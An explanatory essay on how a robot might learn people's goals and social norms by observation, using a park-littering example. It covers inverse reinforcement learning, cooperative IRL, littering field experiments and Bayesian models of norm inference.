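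The model treats every lapse as random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the woman puts every crisp packet in the recycling bin because she wrongly believes that the local plant can process them. More data would not average out this mistake, and the robot would conclude that she wants packets in that bin, when she wants to reduce waste. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that the difficulty remains even for a machine that knows what a person would do in every situation. To separate the person's goals from their mistakes, the machine needs a model of the mistakes, which may be as hard to build as a model of the whole person.

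### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Even with a perfectly rational demonstrator, behaviour does not determine a single reward function. The simplest example is a reward that is the same whatever happens. Every policy is optimal for such a reward, including the one the robot saw, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. The noisily rational model can rule out this reward, because a woman who had it would leave half the packets on the ground.

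Other ambiguities remain. Only the product of β and *Q* appears in the formula, so a woman who cares twice as much but chooses half as reliably would behave exactly the same. The robot could also add to its estimate of her rewards a bonus of 5 for taking hold of a packet and a penalty of 5 for when she stops holding it, including when the walk ends. The two cancel on every walk, so the robot cannot tell whether she enjoys holding litter. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that no amount of data from a single environment can remove this kind of ambiguity.

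A robot that only has to act on her behalf can tolerate some of this ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any reward function with the same best policies as the true one is enough for computing the best policy. Bonuses that cancel out leave that policy unchanged, but a mistake about why she wants the litter gone may change it.

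Suppose she next picks up a drinks can, in a country where shops pay a deposit for empties. She may want a clean park, the deposit, or, if she is a cleaner on her shift, her wages. If each of these is worth 3 to her and the effort of picking up the can subtracts 1, the probability that she picks it up is 0.88 under all three goals. In other situations, the three goals would lead her to act differently.

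| What the robot sees next | She wants a clean park | She wants the deposit | She wants her wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisp packet, which carries no deposit | She picks it up | She walks past | She picks it up |
| A bin beside her as she holds the can | She drops the can in | She keeps the can | She does what her employer asks |
| Litter on her day off | She picks it up | She picks up only the cans | She walks past |
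| Someone else reaches the can first | She is content | She has lost the money | She has less to do for the same pay |

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one third for each goal. Seeing her pick up the can doesn't change these probabilities. If she then picks up a crisp packet during her shift, the probabilities of the clean park and the wages rise to 0.43 each, while the deposit's falls to 0.13. If she picks up another packet on her day off, the probability of the clean park rises to 0.72.

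Theory supports watching the same person under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if a demonstrator is noisily rational, a learner can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or from behaviour with two different degrees of patience. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learner free to choose any environments needs only a few. The robot in the park can't choose so freely. Dropping cans in front of the woman to see what she does would be littering, and the robot can't abolish the deposit or give her a day off.

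Some algorithms instead use a further rule to choose among the reward functions that fit. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats every alternative by the widest margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) chooses the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse, such as that of a park visitor who drops everything. Such a rule excludes the constant reward, but it would not reveal whether the woman was after the deposit. An algorithm also cannot consider the deposit if its description of the park omits it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb the effects of whatever the description omits, so the robot might attribute the value of the money to a preference for tidy grass.

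### What a clean park reveals

The robot may not need to see anyone pick up litter. If people have been using a park all day and the grass is clean, somebody probably made an effort to keep it that way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It considers every history that could have led to the present state and adds up their probabilities:

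$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

Here *s*₀ is the state of the environment when the robot arrives, and θ is again the vector of weights in the reward function. The algorithm assumes that whoever was there before was noisily rational, and searches for the weights that make *s*₀ most probable.

Suppose the wind brought three packets into the park this morning and one visitor came across each of them. If visitors care about the path as in the earlier example, the probability that all three packets are gone is 0.88³, or 0.68. If they don't care, it is 0.27³, or 0.02. If the robot starts at even odds, seeing a clean path raises its probability that visitors care to 0.97. The robot can draw this inference only if it knows about the packets, because if no litter had arrived, the path would be clean whether visitors cared or not.

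Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the method in terms of effort. A result that took effort is unlikely under most reward functions, so it is strong evidence for the few that favour it. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that somebody wanted apples, because apples don't get into baskets on their own. Dust on a vase suggests very little about what people want, because dust settles regardless.

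The researchers tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. In one, the robot had to reach a purple door, and the shortest path went through a vase. The vase was still intact after the owner had been moving about the room, so the robot inferred that she wanted it unbroken and went around it. In another, the robot had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket that had started empty, and began to harvest the rest.

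In a third room, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred both that the owner wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, because either preference would have left almost the same evidence. It put the remaining battery in the train, as she wanted.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the owner was likely to have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave the vase almost no weight and broke it. A corner of the park that nobody visits poses the same problem. The simulations also gave the robot complete knowledge of how the world works and a list of the relevant features, neither of which it would have in a real park.

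A dirty park can mislead the robot too. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that their algorithm will not learn from a messy room that its owner would like it tidy. Similarly, people may hate the litter in a park but have no time to pick it up or no bins to put it in. A clean park is evidence that someone made an effort, but it doesn't show whether that was the visitors or a paid crew.

### A robot that does not want coffee

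Suppose the robot has worked out that the woman wants a clean park. It still has to decide whether to adopt her reward function as its own. Adopting a person's reward function can lead to absurd results. A robot that watches a man every morning can learn that he wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, nobody wants the robot to want coffee. Russell gives the same example, and adds that adopting a person's reward function is fine when the task is driving or flying a helicopter.

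Their remedy is to keep each preference attached to the person who has it. The robot's objective is always to get the man what he wants, and it gets better at this as it learns what that is. According to the Future of Life Institute, such a robot would make him coffee before he asked. In Russell's example, a robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there without adopting the preference itself. If the meat-eaters next door borrow it with its owner's permission, it cooks meat for them.

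Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their formal version *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action and the robot's action. The person knows the weights θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible set of weights. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it.

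Their example of teaching involves paperclips and staples. Harriet, as Russell calls the person in his version, can make two items, and then the robot can make 90 of either kind or 50 of each. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But if she does that here, the robot concludes that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth $1.00, which is 10 cents less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50, which is 50 cents more.

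An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm would misinterpret a person who is deliberately teaching a robot, because it assumes that she acts as though nobody were watching. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots learned more from programmed demonstrators that chose informative routes than from ones that simply collected the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later made larger problems solvable and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

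The woman in the park doesn't know that a robot is learning from her, so she isn't teaching it, and the ordinary assumption fits her better. The cooperative version still matters because it changes the robot's goal. Suppose she lays a trail of crisp packets for a children's treasure hunt. A robot that had taken a clean park as its own goal would clear the trail. A robot whose goal was to give her what she wants would treat the trail as new evidence about that, and could leave it alone. Both robots *adopt* her goal in the broad sense of letting it guide their actions, but only the second stays open to correction.

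### Goals that anyone can serve

The goal of a clean park is easier to share than the goal of drinking coffee. The man's goal is that *he* drinks coffee. If the robot copies the goal and puts itself in his place, it wants to drink coffee, which doesn't help him. The woman's goal is that the path is clean, which doesn't refer to anyone, so a robot that copies it wants exactly what she wants. Philosophers call the man's goal *agent-relative*, because it refers to the person who has it, and the woman's *agent-neutral*.

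A robot can still help with an agent-relative goal, for example by bringing the man his coffee, as long as it keeps track of whose goal it is. But it can't help with some goals. If the woman picks up litter for the exercise, a robot that reaches the packets first defeats her purpose. One way to tell whether she wants the exercise or a clean path is to see how she reacts when the wind blows a packet into the bin. If she only wants the path clean, she will be as pleased as if she had put it there herself, and she should be just as pleased if a robot does it.

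### Whether the robot should pick up litter too

These distinctions make it possible to set out an argument that the robot should join in:

1. The woman values a clean park.
2. Anyone can serve that value, including a robot.
3. Nothing in the robot's role or in other people's rights forbids it to pick up litter.
4. So the robot should pick up litter too.

The conclusion also depends on the robot having some reason to serve her. Its designers can give it one, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do by making the person's reward the robot's own. The robot's role affects how strong that reason is. A robot carrying medicine across the park shouldn't stop for every packet, even though nobody has told it not to.

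The argument works well for a crisp packet, but the next thing on the path is a child's glove. The robot has only seen the woman pick up rubbish, so it can't yet tell whether she wants the path completely clear or only free of litter. Anyone could clear the glove away, so the second premise holds. But the third fails if the robot puts the glove in the bin, because the glove still belongs to someone who may come back for it.

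Russell calculates the value of asking first, using a hotel booking as his example. A robot doesn't know whether its owner would like an expensive hotel. The value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, all equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, she refuses in the 40% of cases where she would dislike the hotel. In the other 60%, the average value is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. The robot in the park can't ask the glove's owner, but it can hang the glove on a railing, which clears the path and leaves the decision to the owner, who knows what the glove is worth.

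The can collector is a harder case. He gathers cans in the park every evening and lives on the deposits. If the robot's description of the park doesn't include deposits, it may conclude that he loves a clean park and try to help by putting all the cans in the bin. The first premise is false of him because he wants the money for himself.

The premise may still be true of the woman, who would be glad to see the cans gone, and anyone can remove them. Whether the third premise holds depends on what counts as a right. The man doesn't own a can before he picks it up, so on a narrow reading the robot takes nothing that belongs to him, but it still leaves him without an income. The argument needs either a broader third premise that covers people's livelihoods as well as their property, or a way to weigh his loss against her gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention people with competing objectives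 only as a possible extension of their model. In this case, the robot can avoid the conflict by picking up the packets and handing him the cans.

A paid cleaner may care only about her wages, but whoever pays them presumably wants the park clean. So the first premise is true of the council that employs her, but not of the cleaner the robot watched. The second premise is also true of the council's goal, since a robot can clean a path as well as she can, but it isn't true of her goal, because she earns the wages only if she does the work.

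Whether the robot should help her therefore depends on her contract. If she earns a fixed wage and has more work than she can manage, she may welcome the help. If the council pays her by the sack, every packet the robot bins costs her money. And if the robot does so well that the council cuts her hours, what began as a single helpful act has become a policy of replacing her, which the council should decide on, not the robot. The robot can't learn any of this by watching her pick up packets, so it has to ask her or the council.

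The argument also doesn't apply to a woman who doesn't care whether the path is clean and picks up the packet only because people in this park expect it of one another. A robot that cleared the path for her would serve a value she doesn't hold. If people in the park expect the same of robots, it would still have a reason to pick up the next packet, but the reason would come from those other people.

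## What makes a social norm more than a common habit

A woman who picks up a crisp packet only because others in the park expect her to is following a social norm. Another woman may pick up packets every day out of habit, without thinking about what others expect. Their behaviour looks the same, so before a robot can learn norms by watching people, its designers need to know how a norm differs from a habit that many people share.

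### Habits, conventions and two kinds of norm

A *personal habit* is something one person does regularly, whatever others do or think. A *convention* is a regularity that people keep to because others do, even though another would have worked as well. On a narrow park path, for example, it doesn't matter whether cyclists ride on the left or the right, as long as they all choose the same side. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of conventions in 1969.

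*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates two meanings of "norm". A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a setting do. It influences others because what everyone is doing is probably sensible. An *injunctive norm* is what most people approve or disapprove of, and it influences others through the prospect of social sanctions. The two are easy to confuse because they usually coincide.

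| Behaviour | Do most people do it? | Would they carry on if others stopped? | Do people disapprove of those who don't? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying an umbrella in the rain | Yes | Yes | No | A descriptive norm only |
| Cycling on the left of the path | Yes | No | Often, because it causes crashes | A convention, usually with an injunctive norm behind it |
| Queueing for ice cream | Yes | Few would | Yes | A descriptive and an injunctive norm |
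| Binning cigarette ends, in a park where everyone drops them | No | Nobody does it now | Yes | An injunctive norm that people break |
| Picking up other people's litter, which one woman always does | No | She would | No | A personal habit |

A behavior can be common without being a norm. Nearly everyone carries an umbrella when it rains, but only to stay dry, and nobody minds a person who would rather get wet. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* uses coffee as an example. Many people take milk in their coffee without demanding that others do, but they do expect others to queue for coffee. The paper defines a norm as an instruction to do or avoid something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community both follow it and demand that the others follow it.

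The cigarette ends are harder to classify. Everyone disapproves of dropping them, which Cialdini and colleagues would call an injunctive norm. But nobody follows the instruction to use a bin, so there is no norm under the two-part definition.

### Bicchieri: conforming on two conditions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a norm by what would lead people to follow it. Nathan Lloyd and Peter Lewis summarise her account in a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). People follow a social norm because they prefer to, provided that they expect others to conform (an *empirical expectation*) and believe that others think they ought to conform (a *normative expectation*). If only the first condition matters to them, as with a fashion in shoes, Bicchieri calls the pattern a descriptive norm.

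She uses that term more narrowly than Cialdini does. It would not cover carrying umbrellas, because people would carry them even if they expected nobody else to.

Her account also explains the cigarette ends. A smoker in that park believes that others disapprove, so the second condition holds. But he sees everyone dropping them, so the first one fails and he drops his too, which need not make him a hypocrite. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri allows a norm to exist without anyone following it, as long as enough people know the rule and would follow it if both conditions held.

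Suppose ten smokers use the park, and each would carry his cigarette end to a bin if he expected at least half of the others to do the same. Whether they all expect everyone to use the bin or nobody to, they will turn out to be right. The smokers want and disapprove of the same things in both cases, but a robot that recorded only what they did would report opposite norms.

### Hadfield and Weingast: a shared classification with sanctions

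Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, instead explain norms through enforcement. They developed their account in *What Is Law?* (2012) to explain law, but it also fits informal rules. A group needs a shared classification of conduct as acceptable or wrong, and its ordinary members uphold it by sanctioning conduct classed as wrong.

The classification has to be shared because sanctioning someone is risky and may not work without others' support. A visitor who scolds a stranger for leaving orange peel on the grass risks an argument, and one scolding may not change much. She has more reason to speak up if she expects the people on the next bench to back her. If half of them think peel doesn't count as litter because it rots, she can't rely on them, and the stranger has little to fear. A notice that lists fruit peel as litter could change this even if nobody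 changed their mind about peel, because each visitor would then know how the others were likely to classify it.

On this account, there is a norm against dropping cigarette ends only if people show their disapproval of those who do it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* objects to building sanctions into the definition, because a community might follow a norm so reliably that it never needed any. The two positions are closer if a norm requires only that people be ready to sanction. In a park where nobody has ever dropped litter, nobody has had a reason to scold anyone, but people might still be ready to.

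Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs. A robot can sometimes see sanctions, but Lloyd and Lewis point out that nobody can observe normative expectations directly.

### What littering experiments found

Before the study in which an accomplice picked up a fast-food bag, Reno and the same two colleagues published five field experiments in 1990. These tested whether descriptive and injunctive norms affect behaviour separately.

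In the first experiment, 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital's multi-storey car park found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or scattered handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups over it. On the way to the car, each driver met an accomplice who either dropped a handbill or just walked past. Overall, 41% of drivers littered in the dirty car park and 11% in the clean one.

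A windy day during the first experiment led to the fourth, which involved 127 drivers. The wind had blown the scattered litter into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there. On earlier days, most drivers who saw the accomplice drop a handbill in the littered car park had dropped theirs too, but on the windy day almost none did. The researchers guessed that swept litter is a sign of disapproval, and tested this by sweeping the litter into three piles for some drivers and leaving it scattered for others.

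| State of the car park | Drivers who littered after the accomplice walked past | Drivers who littered after the accomplice dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (first experiment) | 14% | 6% |
| Littered (first experiment) | 32% | 54% |
| Littered, not swept (fourth experiment) | 33% | 45% |
| Littered, swept into piles (fourth experiment) | 29% | 18% |

The effect of seeing the accomplice drop a handbill varied with the state of the floor. This variation was statistically significant in both experiments, although none of the differences within a row is significant by itself. If drivers had simply copied him, littering would have increased in every row. Cialdini and colleagues argue that his act instead drew attention to the floor, and so to whatever it showed about what people did there or approved of.

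Two of the other experiments left out the accomplice. In one, 358 amusement park visitors received a handbill just before they turned onto a path where 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills already lay. On the clean path 18% littered, compared with 10% when there was one handbill and about 40% when there were eight or sixteen. The dip at one handbill could have been chance, so the second experiment used a more noticeable object, a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind, by the mailboxes of a women's hall of residence. Among 484 residents, the share who dropped a flier was 10.7% when the floor was clean, 26.7% when the rind lay among other litter, and 3.6% when the rind lay there alone, a significant dip from the clean floor.

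The last experiment tested the injunctive norm without a litterer whom people could imitate or dislike. The 259 library visitors were less likely to drop a handbill when its message was closer to the rule against littering. The share who dropped it was 10% when it asked them not to litter, 15% when it was about recycling, 18% for turning off lights, 22% for voting, and 25% for visiting an art museum.

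Later research supports some of these findings better than others. An observational study by Schultz also found more littering where there was already litter, and less where bins were available. Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) ran two field experiments and one online experiment, with 1,798 participants in all, and found less littering in clean places than in dirty ones. But people littered as much around a single piece of litter as in a fully littered place, which is the opposite of the original finding about a single piece. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A focus theory of normative conduct*, records the outcome as mixed.

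Cialdini and Jacobson object in their reply, *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing in replicating* (2021), that the new behavioural results fit poorly with other research on norms and with the replication's own follow-up experiment. The follow-up partly supports their objection, because a single piece of litter made the norm against littering more noticeable, as the original theory predicts, even though people in the field had littered more. However, Bergquist and colleagues also found that the injunctive norm seems to weaken as litter accumulates, as their field results would suggest. The effect of a single piece of litter therefore remains unsettled.

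Reminders of disapproval have had more consistent effects. In the study with the fast-food bag, they reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, whereas Reno and colleagues found that drawing attention to what most people do worked in a much narrower range of settings. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000) reports three experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to norms. The drivers who dropped handbills may therefore have disapproved of littering all along.

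### Why copying people does not teach their norms

If people litter while disapproving of it, a robot that copies them has a problem:

1. An imitator learns what people do.
2. People often break norms that they endorse.
3. So an accurate imitator breaks those norms too.

The log loss used in behaviour cloning is lowest when the policy gives each action the same probability as the demonstrators do. A robot that perfectly copied the drivers in the first experiment would therefore drop its handbill 41% of the time in the littered car park, even if every driver thought littering was wrong. Engineers could instead make the robot always take the most common action. It would then keep the handbill in most conditions, but it would always drop it after seeing the accomplice litter in the littered car park, because 54% of drivers did the same.

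People pick up bad behaviour from their surroundings too. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environments to reflect local cooperative norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake showed children aged nine to eleven a slideshow of an unfamiliar neighbourhood where people behaved either considerately or inconsiderately, for instance by littering. The children formed very different ideas of the neighbourhood's norms depending on which version they saw. Those ideas predicted how many virtual coins they shared with a child from that neighbourhood, even though no slide had shown anyone sharing money.

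In *Learning Normativity*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski bases a research programme on the gap between behaviour and norms. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is language. People sometimes misspell words they know how to spell, yet children still learn the correct spellings from them. A program that only learned to predict people's writing would do best by reproducing the mistakes at the usual rate.

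Demski also argues that inferring a reward function would not fill the gap, because norms come from complex negotiation between people and need not maximise anything that any of them values. In a review of the proposal, Jérémy, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, therefore describes normativity as a different target from both imitation and value learning. The woman who picks up packets only because others expect it illustrates the difference. A reward function fitted to her behaviour might wrongly represent her as liking clean grass.

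Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, who work on business ethics, make a more general objection in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021). They use the term "mimetic" value alignment for machines taking on values by observing people. They argue that this derives an *ought* from an *is*, a kind of step David Hume drew attention to in the eighteenth century. "Most people here drop their cigarette ends" describes behaviour, and nothing about what anyone ought to do follows from it alone. That would require a further premise, such as "people ought to do what most people do", and the littering example is a good reason to reject that premise.

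This objection and the argument about imitators concern different questions, though they are easy to confuse. Which norms the park's visitors hold is a question of fact, though it may be hard to answer. A robot could answer it completely correctly and still not know whether anyone ought to follow those norms, which is a moral question.

### What reprimands, apologies and secrecy add

The argument about imitators seems to assume that people only drop litter or bin it, but they also reprimand others, apologise, hide what they are doing and talk about it. Suppose a man looks round before he drops a cigarette end behind a bench, and says sorry when the park keeper sees him. His apology makes little sense unless he thinks he broke a rule, or at least that the keeper thinks so. Demski accepts that people's behaviour contains a lot of information about their norms.

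A robot would not get that information by copying more of the behaviour. If it copied this man perfectly, it would look round, drop the cigarette end and apologise if anyone saw. If its recordings also included people who scold litterers, it might scold others while still littering itself. To learn the norm, it has to treat the apology as evidence about the act that came before it, which takes inference rather than imitation. So the argument holds for imitation but not for learning from observation in general.

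How much a robot could learn this way depends on how often people react. In a field experiment by Joël Berger and Debra Hevenstone, which the British Psychological Society describes, an experimenter dropped rubbish near a bin in front of commuters. Someone challenged him directly in nearly 8% of cases when the area was clean, but in less than 3% when the researchers had surrounded the bin with refuse bags. At those rates, a robot would have to watch about nine acts of littering in a clean place to have an even chance of hearing a reprimand, and at least 23 in a dirty one. Reprimands were rarer where a robot that relied on behaviour alone would most need correcting, since other studies find that people litter most in dirty surroundings.

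Bystanders sometimes tidied up after the experimenter instead, in 16% of cases in clean surroundings and just over 1% in dirty ones. This is weaker evidence of a norm, since a bystander may just like clean streets. Secrecy is ambiguous too, because someone hiding a birthday present behind a bench will also look round first. Lloyd and Lewis note that even a reprimand may be a mistake or an act of revenge.

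Talk can be more explicit, but people do not always know what influences them. Dear-Ferguson (2025) showed online participants videos of clean and littered places and asked how likely they would be to litter there. In the first of three studies, participants at all four sites underestimated how much other people's behaviour affected their intentions. A robot that asked people why they had littered might therefore get a sincere answer that left out the descriptive norm. However, Dear-Ferguson measured stated intentions rather than actual littering.

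Even perfect evidence of this kind would show only whether a norm exists. Suppose the park's regulars scold a homeless man whenever he sleeps on a bench, and he apologises and moves on. A robot that has watched this several times could correctly conclude that people here disapprove of sleeping on benches. But it could not conclude from this that the disapproval is fair, or that it should wake him.

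Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose combining what a machine observes with ethical principles that do not come from observation. The robot could then use what it has seen to predict how the regulars will react, while a principle about the man's interests counts against waking him. Demski seeks a learning method that treats no source as final, including people's approval. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, his later explanation of the programme, starts from the problem that engineers have no perfect loss function to give a machine. On that view, the robot should treat the regulars' scolding as evidence about how to behave in the park, but allow that they may be wrong.

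## Inferring a norm from what people do

A robot can look for a norm by comparing what different people in a park do, because a norm affects all of them and a personal taste affects only one. It still has to allow for mixed motives, since a woman may pick up a crisp packet both because she enjoys tidying and because others expect her to.

### Two causes of one act

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models how an observer infers a norm from people's actions. In the model, a norm either exists or doesn't for everyone present, and each person separately has or lacks a desire to act in a certain way. The probability that someone acts depends on both the norm and their own desire. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to estimate the norm and the desires together. The model covers only injunctive norms, which concern what people should do,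 because an observer can learn what most people do by counting.

A norm might also change what people want, and the paper compares three versions of the model that differ on this point.

| Version | How a norm leads the woman to pick up litter |
|---|---|
| Directly and through desires | She comes to want to pick up litter, and the norm also gives her a reason to do it when she doesn't want to |
| Directly only | The norm has no effect on what she wants, but she picks up litter because people expect it |
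| Through desires only | The norm makes her want to pick up litter, and if it fails to do that, it has no effect |

Tan and Ong compare the second version to Kant's distinction between desire and duty, and the third to Hume's view that only desires move people to act. They ask which of the three versions matches the way ordinary people think about each other, and do not claim that any of them is the correct philosophy of norms.

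The versions differ in how much an observer should learn from a violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a street without a norm against littering, 40% of people want to drop a piece of waste paper and 80% of those do, so the probability that a given person drops it is 0.32. A norm might halve the share of people who want to drop it, the share of those who go ahead, or both. Halving one share lowers the probability to 0.16, and halving both lowers it to 0.08. An observer who initially gives the norm a probability of 0.5 and then sees someone drop the paper should lower that probability to 0.33 if the norm halves one share, or to 0.2 if it halves both.

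### Trays and waste paper

To test the versions, Tan and Ong recruited 200 participants in the United States through an online marketplace. Each read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table instead of taking it to the return station. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street. An onlooker in each story can ask the person to put things right or say nothing.

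The second story was about dropping litter. The paper's introduction suggests that people who see someone pick up rubbish usually attribute it to an obligation rather than enjoyment, but the experiment did not test this.

Some participants judged how likely the norm and the desires were, and how likely people were to act with or without them. The researchers used these answers to set the probabilities in each version. About 50 other participants per story estimated the norm and the desires from what the characters had done. The table shows how closely each version's predictions correlated with those estimates. The last two rows are for simpler models that leave out either norms or desires.

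| Model | Littering | Tray return |
|---|---|---|
| Norm acts directly and through desires | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Norm acts directly only | 0.887 | 0.974 |
| Norm acts through desires only | 0.828 | 0.981 |
| Desires without a norm | 0.772 | 0.944 |
| Norm without desires | 0.461 | 0.384 |

The version in which norms act in both ways did best for littering but worst of the three for trays, where it did no better than the model without a norm. The correlations also compare only a few average judgements, so a high value is weaker evidence than it seems.

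The participants' other answers provide better evidence for the first version. In both stories, they thought a norm would change what people wanted, which counts against the second version. They also thought a norm would affect what people did even when their desires stayed the same, which counts against the third. Tan and Ong suggest that the littering story separated the versions more clearly because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want.

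In both stories, participants became less sure that the norm existed when the character broke it, and more sure again when the onlooker objected. An increase after someone complied was harder to detect, because many participants were already sure that the norm existed. So the experiment shows more about how people learn from violations than about how they learn from compliance, such as a woman picking up a packet.

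### Why two people count for more than two packets

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a robot could learn from the woman. To keep it simple, it uses the version in which a norm has no effect on desires. The probability that the park has a norm of picking up litter is 0.3, and the probability that any given person enjoys doing so is 0.2. Someone who comes upon a packet picks it up with the following probability:

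| | Norm | No norm |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys picking up litter | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't enjoy it | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The robot doesn't know whether the woman enjoys picking up litter, so it averages over both possibilities. With a norm, the probability that she picks up the packet is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.58. Without one, it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.156. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(N \mid \text{one act}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.58}{0.3 \times 0.58 + 0.7 \times 0.156} \approx 0.61$$

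Suppose the woman then picks up a second packet. Her tastes haven't changed, so the robot has to work out the probability of both acts for someone who enjoys picking up packets and for someone who doesn't, before averaging the two. The probability of both acts is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.5², or 0.362, with a norm and 0.098 without one. The probability of a norm stays at 0.61.

If a man picks up the second packet instead, his tastes are independent of hers, so the probability of both acts is 0.58² with a norm and 0.156² without one. The probability of a norm then rises to 0.86.

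| What the robot sees | Probability of a norm | Probability that the woman enjoys it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| She picks up one packet | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| She picks up two | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| She picks up ten | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| She picks up one, and a man picks up another | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| She picks up one, and a man walks past another | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Two people who each pick up one packet are slightly better evidence of a norm than one person who picks up ten. Without a norm, hardly anyone picks up litter unless they enjoy it, and one person in five enjoys it. If one person picks up all the packets, that person's enjoyment is enough to explain any number of them. If two people each pick up a packet independently without a norm, both probably have to enjoy it, and the probability of that is only 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

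The man's behaviour also changes the robot's estimate of whether the woman enjoys what she did. When he picks up a packet, a norm becomes a better explanation for her action, so the probability that she enjoys it falls from 0.54 to 0.40. When he walks past, the probability rises to 0.64.

All this assumes that the two people's tastes are independent. Suppose the woman and the man belong to a club whose members either all enjoy picking up litter or all don't. The man's act is then no more evidence of a norm than a second act by the woman would be, and the probability of a norm stays at 0.61. A robot would therefore learn more by watching strangers who arrive separately than by following a group of friends round the park.

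Even strangers may act alike because they have the same private reason, as when people put up umbrellas in the rain to stay dry. A robot that considers only unusual tastes and norms as explanations would mistake this behavior for a norm, so it also needs to know what people would have done without one.

### What people could have done instead

Some methods infer norms by comparing what people did with the other ways they could have reached the same goal. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes one that dates from 2013. A program called a plan recogniser identifies the goal behind a series of actions, and a second program, a planner, lists the other ways to reach it. In the paper's example, if people travelling from Aberdeen to Paris could go through London but never do, there may be a norm against going that way.

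Suppose a visitor to the park has an empty crisp packet. He could drop it on the grass, put it in a bin or take it home, and he puts it in a bin. The robot notes that using the bin may be obligatory, because he did it, and that dropping the packet or taking it home may be forbidden, because he did neither. The next visitor takes her packet home, so there is no obligation to use the bin and no rule against taking packets home. The only possible prohibition left is on dropping packets on the grass.

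The robot keeps a set *F* of possible prohibitions and a set *O* of possible obligations, and updates both after each visitor:

$$F \leftarrow (F \cup U) \setminus S \qquad\qquad O \leftarrow O \cap V$$

*U* contains what this visitor could have done but didn't, *V* contains what the visitor did, and *S* contains everything any visitor has done so far. *O* starts with every possible obligation and can only shrink.

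The method does not rely on sanctions, so it can work in a park where nobody breaks the rules. But *S* only grows, so if a third visitor drops his packet, the robot permanently rules out a ban on littering. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose an extension that counts how often behaviour fits each possible norm and how often it doesn't, and accepts a norm when the ratio is high enough.

In 2016, they and two other researchers tried odds instead. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, consider the counting method too demanding of memory for environments of any reasonable size. Their own method compares each candidate norm *H* with the hypothesis *H*₀ that there are no norms:

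$$\frac{P(H \mid d)}{P(H_0 \mid d)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(d \mid H)}{P(d \mid H_0)}$$

With the numbers from the park, the odds of a norm start at 3 to 7. Each person who picks up a packet multiplies them by 0.58 / 0.156, or 3.7, and each one who walks past multiplies them by 0.42 / 0.844, or about a half. A violation therefore makes a norm less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it takes about two people walking past to cancel out one who picks up a packet.

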